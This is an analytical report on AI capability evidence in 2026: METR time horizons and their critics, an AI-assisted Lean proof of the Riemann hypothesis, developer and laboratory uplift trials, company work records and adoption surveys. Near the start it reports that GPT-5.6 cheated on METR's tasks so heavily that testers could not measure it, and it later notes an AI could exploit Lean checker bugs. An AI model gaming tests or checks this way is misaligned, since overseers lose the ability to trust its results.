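By then the best models were also becoming hard to measure. To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR's confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that it rated at eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In May it began to warn that any figure above 16 hours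 was unreliable. Cheating made measurement even harder. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 if it counted as success, and trusted neither figure.

In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on new sets of tasks and found the time horizon doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of tenfold a year. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and others are more open-ended.

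The models did much worse when a task called for judgement. In one test they had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, they were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. These skills are important for automating AI research, because a researcher has to decide which experiments are worth running as well as write the code. They are also relevant to METR's assessment of Anthropic's progress, from which the company redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

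Even here the models are improving. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations; a year earlier, models had been clearly below it. Presumably a design can be competent without being one METR would want to use. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. A program can score thousands of coding attempts overnight, but an expert has to read each proposed evaluation, and experts may disagree about it.

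### The graph's critics

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's original tasks were unlike real work. METR had listed many of the differences itself. A program scored every result, no other people or agents were involved, a single mistake rarely had serious consequences, and the environment hardly changed unless the model changed it. METR also rated its tasks for "messiness", and no model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the main result.

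He also doubts that success always shows ability. Most of the original tasks came from a collection called HCAST, and about a third of the tasks in that collection have published solutions, which models may have memorised during training.

His most serious objection concerns the times METR recorded for humans doing the tasks. METR recruited testers mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and used 286 successful attempts at 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. It also paid by the hour, so slow workers earned more. METR offered bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest, but a tester with no chance of being the fastest would still have gained by going slowly. At $80 an hour, on a task that took four hours on average, the fastest tester would have earned an extra $320, the same as the pay for four more hours of work.

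These problems seem to affect the horizons themselves much more than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because an error that doubles all the human times also doubles every model's horizon, so the ratio between an old model and a new one stays the same.

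Only an error that varies with task length could change the trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out one such error. METR may have had stronger people do the harder tasks, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short and the true trend steeper than METR's.

In their 2025 post *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and Ernest Davis praised METR's tasks as diverse and often challenging but objected to measuring difficulty by how long a task takes a human. The time a person needs to count the words in a passage depends on its length, and answering a question can take any amount of time. They thought someone could assemble two reasonable sets of such tasks, one averaging 30 seconds and the other 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half of each right. They also asked where songwriting would go on the graph, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on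 "Hallelujah" on and off for years.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested whether human time predicts difficulty for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any more difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes. Most of the jump from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 therefore falls within the range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult. The later rise to 12 hours falls outside it, so this flaw can't explain away the recent progress.

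Marcus and Davis were right that human time is an uneven measure, and that the graph doesn't show which particular tasks a model will fail. But they went too far in saying that the axis made too little sense to use for prediction. They also objected that people on social media were applying a result about software to every kind of thinking. METR has since found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons, so a 12-hour horizon for software is almost no guide to the horizon for, say, legal advice.

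METR's November update does the most to address the complaint about unrealistic tasks, because its tasks had no single right answer and people judged some of the results. The longer tasks should also make strong models easier to measure. Witkin's doubts about the human times are harder to address with longer tasks, because having several experts attempt each one costs more. Marcus's point about other fields largely stands, since the update concentrates on abilities that matter for AI research. The update is also still a set of tests. For work inside OpenAI, *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

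### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On the day METR published its update, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The problem had been open since 1859, and Understanding AI calls it the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives an accessible version, in which each whole number *x* above 1 has a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime. For the numbers up to a million, these chances add up to about 78,627. The actual number of primes is 78,498, about 130 fewer. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the range, which here is 1,000. Mathematicians had known since 1896 that the percentage error shrinks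 towards zero as the range grows, but they could not rule out errors much larger than the square root.

Riemann's hypothesis is about the zeta function, which starts as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers *s*. His hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every value of *s* that makes the function zero lies on the line where the real part of *s* is 1/2. Earlier in 2026, AI had already proved that, with the same exceptions, none lies more than 3/8 from this line. Aaronson says that this weaker result has most of the consequences for number theory that the full hypothesis would have, and that Alpöge's proof covers a more general version of the hypothesis.

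Alpöge released about 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, rather than an ordinary paper. An author states a theorem in Lean and then gives the steps of the proof, each of which must follow from a definition, an axiom or something already proved. A program checks the steps and rejects the proof if one doesn't follow. Much of the groundwork comes from mathlib, a shared library of more than two million lines that hundreds of people have built over several years.

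A proof this long needs a checker. An author who made only one mistake per million lines would make about 17 in 17.4 million lines, and one may be enough to invalidate the proof. With Lean, Claude could propose any number of wrong steps as long as it eventually found a step that passed. Errors therefore couldn't accumulate as they do when an agent does an ordinary task.

The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several Lean checkers had accepted every step. The organisations behind Lean and mathlib said they had full confidence in the proof. Aaronson had pointed out that bugs in Lean had previously let people "prove" that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such a bug. But he saw no sign of that here, and no AI result with a Lean certificate had ever needed to be withdrawn. For this proof to be wrong, several checking programs would have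 to share an unnoticed fault.

It also followed a series of other results. In May an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for fluid flow, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. A series like this is hard to explain by luck, though a single proof might have been a lucky match between a model and a problem.

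### Ability, autonomy and understanding

The proof is strong evidence of ability. Many doubts about benchmarks arise because a model may have seen the answers, but Claude could not have recalled a published proof of the Riemann hypothesis because there wasn't one. The result also didn't depend on lenient grading.

The result is much weaker evidence of autonomy. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called it "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician who also knows a great deal about AI, had guided the work for months. He concluded that current AI could not have done it alone. That doesn't quite follow, because the model may have needed less guidance than Alpöge gave. Singal (2026) says that Alpöge gave Claude more of the credit.

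The model must have written nearly all of the proof's 17.4 million lines of Lean, since someone writing 1,000 lines every day would need almost 48 years. But the mathematician's guidance may have been the larger contribution. A few sentences choosing a promising approach, or pointing out early that one has failed, might save the model months of wasted effort. A fairer test of their contributions would be to give the same model to mathematicians of different abilities, and to no mathematician at all, and see which attempts produce a proof.

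One issue is whether people understand Alpöge's proof. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in March that people prize problems like this partly because they expect a solution to need new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Nobody could yet say whether the proof contained either. Marcus put its length at 250,000 pages and said that no new techniques or general lessons had emerged. Aaronson thinks mathematicians will be satisfied only once they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which will probably take years.

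The proof's length is already less of an obstacle. Within about a week, Anthropic had used Claude to cut it by 99.6%, to 76,000 lines, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. At the same number of lines per page, Marcus's 250,000 pages would shrink to about 1,100. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI and shared his work with colleagues months earlier, has a 900-page draft of a rival proof. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it holds up, people will have two proofs to learn from, and Masullo can explain the thinking behind his.

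A Lean checker can't settle the other issue, which is whether Claude understands the proof. A sceptic can maintain that the model only predicts tokens and has no grasp of what a prime number is. But people who made this claim often predicted that such a system would fail at problems requiring real mathematical thought. If a system without understanding can prove the Riemann hypothesis, its lack of understanding is a poor guide to what it can do in mathematics.

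### Reactions to the proof

Marcus's strongest argument was that the proof depended on resources that have no equivalent in medicine, business or robotics. Lean could check every step, and mathlib supplied a huge store of theorems in exactly the right form. Marcus said he had predicted in 2024 that methods based on verification would help mathematics more than other fields. He could also point out that Lean is the sort of symbolic program he has long wanted to combine with neural networks, although here the network had to come up with the steps.

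He compared the moment to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which he described as an amazing but specialised use of brute force that led to little else. The comparison suits the method, which may not transfer to problems without a checker. It suits the machine less well, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas models in the Claude family also write software, answer questions and summarise documents. Understanding AI takes no side and suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics while still struggling to plan a wedding.

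Others rejected the proof itself. On the day of the announcement, Jennifer Nielsen, who described herself as a graduate student in physics, claimed to have found a potentially fatal flaw. On 23 November, after the people responsible for Lean and mathlib had endorsed the proof, she repeated that the code did not prove the hypothesis. According to Singal, accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers spread her claims, and Marcus helped amplify them, even though he treated the result as a real achievement in his own essay.

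Singal spent much of his article on Nielsen's background. Her university told him that she had left its physics doctoral programme in 2017, and she had also claimed to have solved the Riemann and Navier–Stokes problems herself. But people without credentials sometimes find real errors, so the checkers' acceptance of the proof is a better reason to dismiss her objection. To overturn a proof like this, a critic has to show that the theorem stated in the code, which is public, isn't the Riemann hypothesis, or that the proof depends on a bug the checkers share.

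Singal thinks the story appealed to people who believe that AI companies constantly exaggerate and that the industry will soon collapse. They do resemble the sceptics Newton described, but other sceptics have made a more careful complaint about novelty. In *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an essay about AI companies' claims over the summer, Gebru and Bender (2026) argued that mathematical results had turned out to be less original than they first appeared. The methods in Alpöge's proof may also turn out to be less original than they appear, but the result is new, since nobody had published a proof of the theorem before.

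### Which doubts survive

In mathematics, language models can now do more than repeat or reshuffle what they have read, unless "reshuffling" covers any proof built from known rules, which would include most human proofs too. AI's abilities have also kept growing since the end of 2024, when Newton wrote. The best horizon in Lee's account went from 40 minutes to 12 hours in about 14 months. Even the bottom of METR's range for Opus 4.6, 5 hours, is more than seven times o1's 40 minutes.

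Marcus's narrower prediction, that enlarging language models would bring diminishing returns, could still be correct. Much of the improvement since then has come from reinforcement learning and from giving models tools and checkers. But anyone who took his prediction as a forecast of what AI products could do was badly misled.

Doubts about reliability have held up well. A model that completes half of all 12-hour tasks will still fail at many short ones. Its 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon, so the usable task length shrinks quickly when people need to depend on the result. In a test of everyday jobs involving emails, calendars and bills, the leading agents failed more than a third of their attempts. GPT-6 Astra did best, but it succeeded in all three runs of the same task less than half the time, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*.

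Sceptics can also still say that AI has poor judgement about what is worth doing, at least in research. METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed, and Alpöge chose the problem that Claude helped to solve. This criticism may not hold for long, given how much the models' evaluation designs improved in a year.

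## How far test results carry over to real work

An employer considering an AI model mainly wants to know how much better or faster staff would work with it than without it, which researchers call uplift. A time horizon doesn't measure this. A model may save an expert an afternoon on a job it can't finish alone, and it may save no time on a job it can finish if explaining the job and checking the result takes longer than doing the work.

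### Programmers with and without AI

The most direct way to measure uplift is to randomly allow AI on some of people's tasks and forbid it on the rest. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 programmers and 246 tasks from mature software projects, which the programmers had worked on for an average of five years. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

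According to METR's summary, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts were even further off. Economists predicted that AI would save 39% of the time, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

The trial was small, and METR's confidence interval ran from 2% slower to 39% slower, so the true slowdown may have been close to zero. People who know a project that well also have less to gain from help than newcomers. The finding that participants misjudged their own speed may hold up longer than the finding about speed itself, because it depends more on people, who have changed far less than the models since then.

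METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reported results from 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The ten returning programmers were 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new programmers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

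METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the trial tended to lose the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some programmers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept the restrictions on using AI.

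A trial could understate how much time AI saves if programmers keep out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save half an hour on each of seven tasks and eight hours on each of the other three, which is 27.5% of the total time. If the programmer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of 5%.

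*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the programmers had predicted a substantial saving. The programmers therefore seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, which makes METR's worry that they held back such tasks more credible. A reanalysis can't measure the speed-up on tasks that were never submitted.

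Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, noticed posts claiming that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. METR had not claimed this. It called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any change, though it thought programmers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. Citing the 19% slowdown as a fact about current AI is a similar mistake in the other direction.

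This kind of trial is also getting harder to run. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the method is now unreliable, partly because many programmers run several agents at once. If someone works on one task while an agent works on another, it isn't clear how many minutes to count towards each.

### Novices in a laboratory

By the summer of 2025, AI models were already scoring well on written biology tests, and some researchers feared that they could help an amateur make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes an experiment that summer in which 153 people with hardly any experience attempted a series of tasks in a real laboratory, similar to those involved in building a virus. About half, picked at random, could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet.

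About four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with about five of the others (6.6%). The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

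AI did not turn the novices in this trial into competent laboratory workers, but it may well have helped them a little. Hardly anyone in either group finished, and the trial was too small to reliably detect even a doubling from five people to ten. The result also doesn't show how much a model from late 2026 would help.

### Self-reports and lines of code

Since trials are slow and awkward, AI companies often ask their staff how much AI helps. In a survey from May, METR (2026) found that respondents' median estimates were that AI had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable and had made them three times as fast. Speed can increase more than value. For example, if AI helps someone make a chart in one hour that would have taken five hours by hand, but the chart was only worth two hours' work, the person was five times as fast but got twice as much value from the hour.

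METR listed reasons to doubt the survey answers. One is that respondents put the gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times, but METR's first trial, which was under way that month, found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI and believed they were faster. The survey covered different people and asked about value instead of time, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but they give little reason to trust people's memories.

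Anthropic's staff gave much larger estimates in informal Slack polls, where they said the company's newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae (2026). METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined an earlier, smaller claim, that AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. If that were true, Anthropic should be equally happy to give up AI altogether and have every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings, thinking and writing as well as code. The author thought this very unlikely.

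Counting code avoids relying on people's memory. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025, although Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that the increase still implied more than a twofold uplift in productivity, but others at METR disagree.

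The calculation assumes that each new line is as useful and as concise as the lines people used to write. If code accounts for a third of research output, then under a common formula from economics, eight times as much code multiplies output by the cube root of eight, or two. If the new lines are only half as useful, the multiplier falls to about 1.6.

### Agents at work in OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published the most detailed records of how agents do on real tasks. In September 2026 it explained that AI software reviews researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimates how long each task would have taken a person and decides whether the agent succeeded. The published success rates leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Over the previous six months, more than half of even the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

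OpenAI reported in November that agents working on their own succeeded at 46% of tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

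Some of the improvement could come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over. OpenAI warned that staff may have done this as the models got better, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. People may have learned to avoid hopeless requests, which would exaggerate the improvement, or started to try harder ones, which would hide some of it.

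The technology writer Ramez Naam has used these records to argue that benchmarks badly exaggerate what AI can do. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he looked at the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. It was about nine minutes at Google, which had published a similar chart for one period, and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's, or roughly six and nine hours.

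Naam had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for impossible or ambiguous requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Without these adjustments, the gap would be wider. OpenAI's two October figures also allow a rough check. If each range of task lengths counts as its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, METR's curve fits both figures with a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes.

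That agrees with Naam almost exactly, but the agreement is partly luck. The calculation fits a curve through two points and extends it to tasks far shorter than those the points cover. The 80% horizon would be 24 minutes if the lower of the two success rates were 33% instead of 35%, and 10 minutes if it were 37%. Naam is probably right that 80% success holds only for tasks that take minutes, but the exact number is unreliable.

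The same calculation for March gives task lengths of about 50 minutes at 50% success and 13 minutes at 80%. By this calculation, the length at 50% more than doubled in seven months, while the length at 80% hardly changed. Naam also found slow growth at 80%. METR's headline figures are for 50% success, so Naam and the forecasters disagree partly because they want different levels of reliability from an agent.

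Anthropic's own figures are more favourable. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The figure was unaudited, and Anthropic had filed to go public only days earlier. Anthropic may also have counted different tasks or defined success differently.

OpenAI's records support the claim that agents can't yet do research work unsupervised, but they fit poorly with the claim that agents are useless. In October the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The staff may be biased because their employer sells the agents,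 but they also see the agents fail every day.

### The standard expected of staff

OpenAI's rates depend on software to judge success, but the research group Epoch AI graded models' work by hand in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026. It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and compared the results with what it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task.

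Claude Fable 5.2 scored an average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two are almost level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, so someone choosing between them by benchmark would have missed a large difference. Two Claude models matched the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. In research tasks, however, models tended to reuse old ideas, stop at a first attempt and miss the important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, so asking a model to review its own work would probably not have helped much.

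All the tasks came from one employer, which does mostly research and analysis, and a customer-service department might get very different results. Work that falls short of the standard can still be useful, since an employee may be able to finish a good draft much faster than starting from nothing. But the missing part may be the hard part, such as noticing that the analysis answers the wrong question. An average grade doesn't show which is the case.

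### Has AI sped up Anthropic?

A company could also look at its overall progress, which would reflect any uplift that reached its products. METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with access to internal test scores, data on training and about 15 interviews. It used Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmark results.

In the results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic's pace on this index has increased by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. From all its evidence, METR estimated a factor of about two but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

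METR estimated that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If that means 80% of the extra progress, then without AI's help Anthropic would have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. Rodriguez gives some of METR's reasoning in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but METR didn't think they explained why it had lasted. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause.

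Outsiders cannot check most of this because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, acknowledged the problem but said that revealing what drove the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That may be a good reason for secrecy, but readers still have to take METR's judgement on trust. METR did at least go further than Anthropic had, since it thought the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

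The philosopher Toby Ord read the scores differently. A model called Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump. After allowing for that, Ord found progress only about 1.4 times as fast, which is just below the confidence interval for the index but within the range METR considered possible. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were never METR's main evidence, only the part that Anthropic didn't redact. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look impressive.

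According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but they left open how much of it came from AI. This conflicts with METR's finding less than it seems to, because METR ruled out training compute, and companies also spend money on researchers, data, experiments and running agents. If Anthropic gets more research done by paying to run more copies of Claude, the gain comes from both spending and AI, and how to divide the credit is partly a matter of definition.

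Whatever the cause, the acceleration is in scores on tests that are easy to grade. METR's assessment suggests that AI is very useful in one real workplace, but it measured that workplace's output by improvement on benchmarks. How much faster Claude is improving at messier work remains unknown.

### Why the results differ

| Evidence | Models | Users | Source of the tasks | What the researchers measured |
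|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | Early 2025 | Experts on their own projects | The programmers' own work | Time taken |
| Hong and colleagues' trial | Mid-2025 | Novices | The researchers | Completing laboratory tasks |
| OpenAI's records | March to October 2026 | AI researchers | Whatever they chose to delegate | Success without human help |
| Epoch AI's test | Late 2026 | None | Epoch AI's own work | Quality against a staff standard |
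| METR's study of Anthropic | Up to October 2026 | Anthropic's staff | Benchmarks | How fast scores rose |

Task selection can bias a result in either direction. METR's second trial lost tasks that were ideal for AI, so it probably underestimated uplift. OpenAI's researchers choose what to give an agent, and presumably keep back much of the work they think it would ruin. If so, the agent's success rates overstate how well it would do on research work in general. Benchmark designers select even more strongly, because they need tasks that a program can mark.

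Missing context explains part of the gap Naam found. METR times people who are new to a project, and a specialist who knows it may be up to ten times as fast. An agent that can do a task that takes an insider 16 minutes may therefore be doing one that would take METR's testers two hours and 40 minutes. Correcting for this tenfold difference would shrink the gap at OpenAI from a factor of 33 to about three. Ten is the largest correction Naam mentions, so the real gap is probably wider.

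Some failures at work also have nothing to do with how long a task is. The agent may lack a password, or the request may depend on a conversation it never saw. The hypothetical model in the explanation of METR's curve has a 50% horizon of 20 hours and an 80% horizon of about four. If 15% of tasks at every length failed for such reasons, the 50% horizon would drop to about 13 hours. The 80% horizon would drop to about 48 minutes, because the model would have to succeed at 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall. If a quarter of all tasks failed like this, no task would be short enough for 80% success. An office could fix many such failures by giving the agent better access, without changing the model.

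Unclear goals are harder to fix. A benchmark must define success exactly, but a manager may not know what counts as success until they see the result. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. That is one user's impression, though it fits the model's results in Epoch AI's test. Such a weakness could also explain why a model that matches Claude on benchmarks does worse at ordinary work.

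A person who delegates a task to an AI agent has to explain the task and check the result. Suppose this takes *c* hours in total, the task takes *t* hours by hand, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. If the agent fails, the person does the task by hand. Delegating takes *c* + (1 − *p*)*t* hours of the person's time on average, so it saves time only when *c* is less than *pt*.

For a three-hour task and an agent that succeeds 46% of the time, the agent saves time on average only if explaining the task and checking the result take less than about 1 hour 23 minutes. If they take half an hour, the average time per task falls from three hours to 2.1. If they take an hour and 40 minutes, it rises to almost 3.3. The same agent can therefore speed one person up and slow another down. This also explains how OpenAI's researchers can value agents that fail at more than half of such tasks. The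 calculation assumes that the person notices every failure, but TechRadar reports that work that looks complete can still contain mistakes that need substantial correction.

The age of the models affects *p*, and the user's skill affects *t* and *c*. The experts in METR's first trial were quick by hand, so they had little time to save, and early-2025 models failed often enough to waste some of it. Newer models raise *p*, which is probably why the ten who came back appeared faster with AI. A novice takes much longer by hand and so has more to gain, but often can't tell good advice from bad. A programmer can run the tests within minutes and ask the agent to try again, while a beginner growing cells may not find out that the advice was wrong until the cells have died days later.

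## How far AI is embedded in work and institutions

A tool can spread to almost every office while saving each user very little time, so adoption needs its own evidence. In Platformer, Newton wrote that AI was "more embedded in our systems" than sceptics admitted, and his main figure was ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users. Counting users is only one of four ways to measure embeddedness:

1. **Reach:** how many people and organisations use AI.
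2. **Intensity:** how often they use it, and for what.
3. **Dependence:** how hard it would be for them to stop.
4. **Authority:** which decisions AI makes without a person's approval.

An insurance company might have all 1,000 employees use a chatbot to tidy up their letters while a person still decides every claim. The chatbot's reach would be 100% and its authority zero, and without it the letters would just take a little longer. Reach would stay the same if the company let a program reject claims instead, but the change could greatly affect customers.

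### How many people and firms use AI

ChatGPT's weekly users have quadrupled since Newton wrote, to more than 1.2 billion. The number of paying customers has grown faster, to more than 100 million according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. Press estimates put the number at about 15.5 million at the end of 2024. Paying customers now equal roughly 8% of weekly users, up from 5%. They include accounts that employers buy for staff, so some of these customers didn't choose the product themselves.

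Advertising now helps to cover the cost of users who don't pay. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports that adverts in ChatGPT bring in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, which is less than a dollar a year for each weekly user.

Google's Gemini app and Meta's AI assistant each have about a billion users too, but TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* points out that both companies count monthly users. A monthly count can be much higher than a weekly one. If 1,000 people each open a chatbot once a month, its monthly count is 1,000 and its weekly count is about 230. Adding the companies' totals would also count many people two or three times.

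Population surveys avoid this double counting. Around 40% of people in the European Union said in early 2026 that they used generative AI at least weekly, according to HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly*.

Official figures for businesses are mostly lower. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share saying yes was between 17% and 20%, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that it was 24.2% by late October. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it was about 41%.

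European statistical offices count only firms with at least ten employees. In Germany, 37% of these firms used AI in 2026, up from 26% a year earlier, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Across the EU, the share was 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat figures cited in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Rates differ widely between countries, with Romania at 5.2% and Denmark at 42%, according to Știrile ProTV's *România, pe ultimul loc în UE la utilizarea inteligenței artificiale*.

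### Why surveys disagree

Two surveys of the same country can differ widely. *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026), by the German industry association Bitkom, found that 57% of companies used AI, 20 percentage points more than the official figure for that year. Bitkom normally surveys companies with at least 20 employees, which probably explains part of the gap.

The range in the United States is wider still. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared rates from three surveys for the Federal Reserve. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, adds a fourth rate for roughly the same months.

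| Survey | Who answers | What the rate counts | Rate in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau's business survey | Firms | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| The same survey, weighted by employment | Firms | Workers whose firm uses AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Workers whose firm uses AI | 78% |

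Allen thinks the biggest reason for the differences is what each survey counts. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but those firms employ only 27% of workers. If 15% of these small firms and 80% of larger ones use AI, then 18% of all firms use it, but 63% of workers have an employer that does.

But weighting can't explain the whole gap. When the Census Bureau weighted its own results by employment, the rate rose only to 32%, still 46 points below the survey of executives. Some executives may feel they ought to report using AI because investors and boards expect it. Firms answering the Census Bureau may also think it is asking only about substantial use, which is what the bureau originally wanted to measure.

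The wording of the survey question also affects the measured rate of AI use. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed this to "in any of its business functions". A furniture maker whose bookkeeper asks a chatbot to write payment reminders could truthfully answer no to the first question and yes to the second. Among manufacturers, the share answering yes rose from about 5% to 12% with the change.

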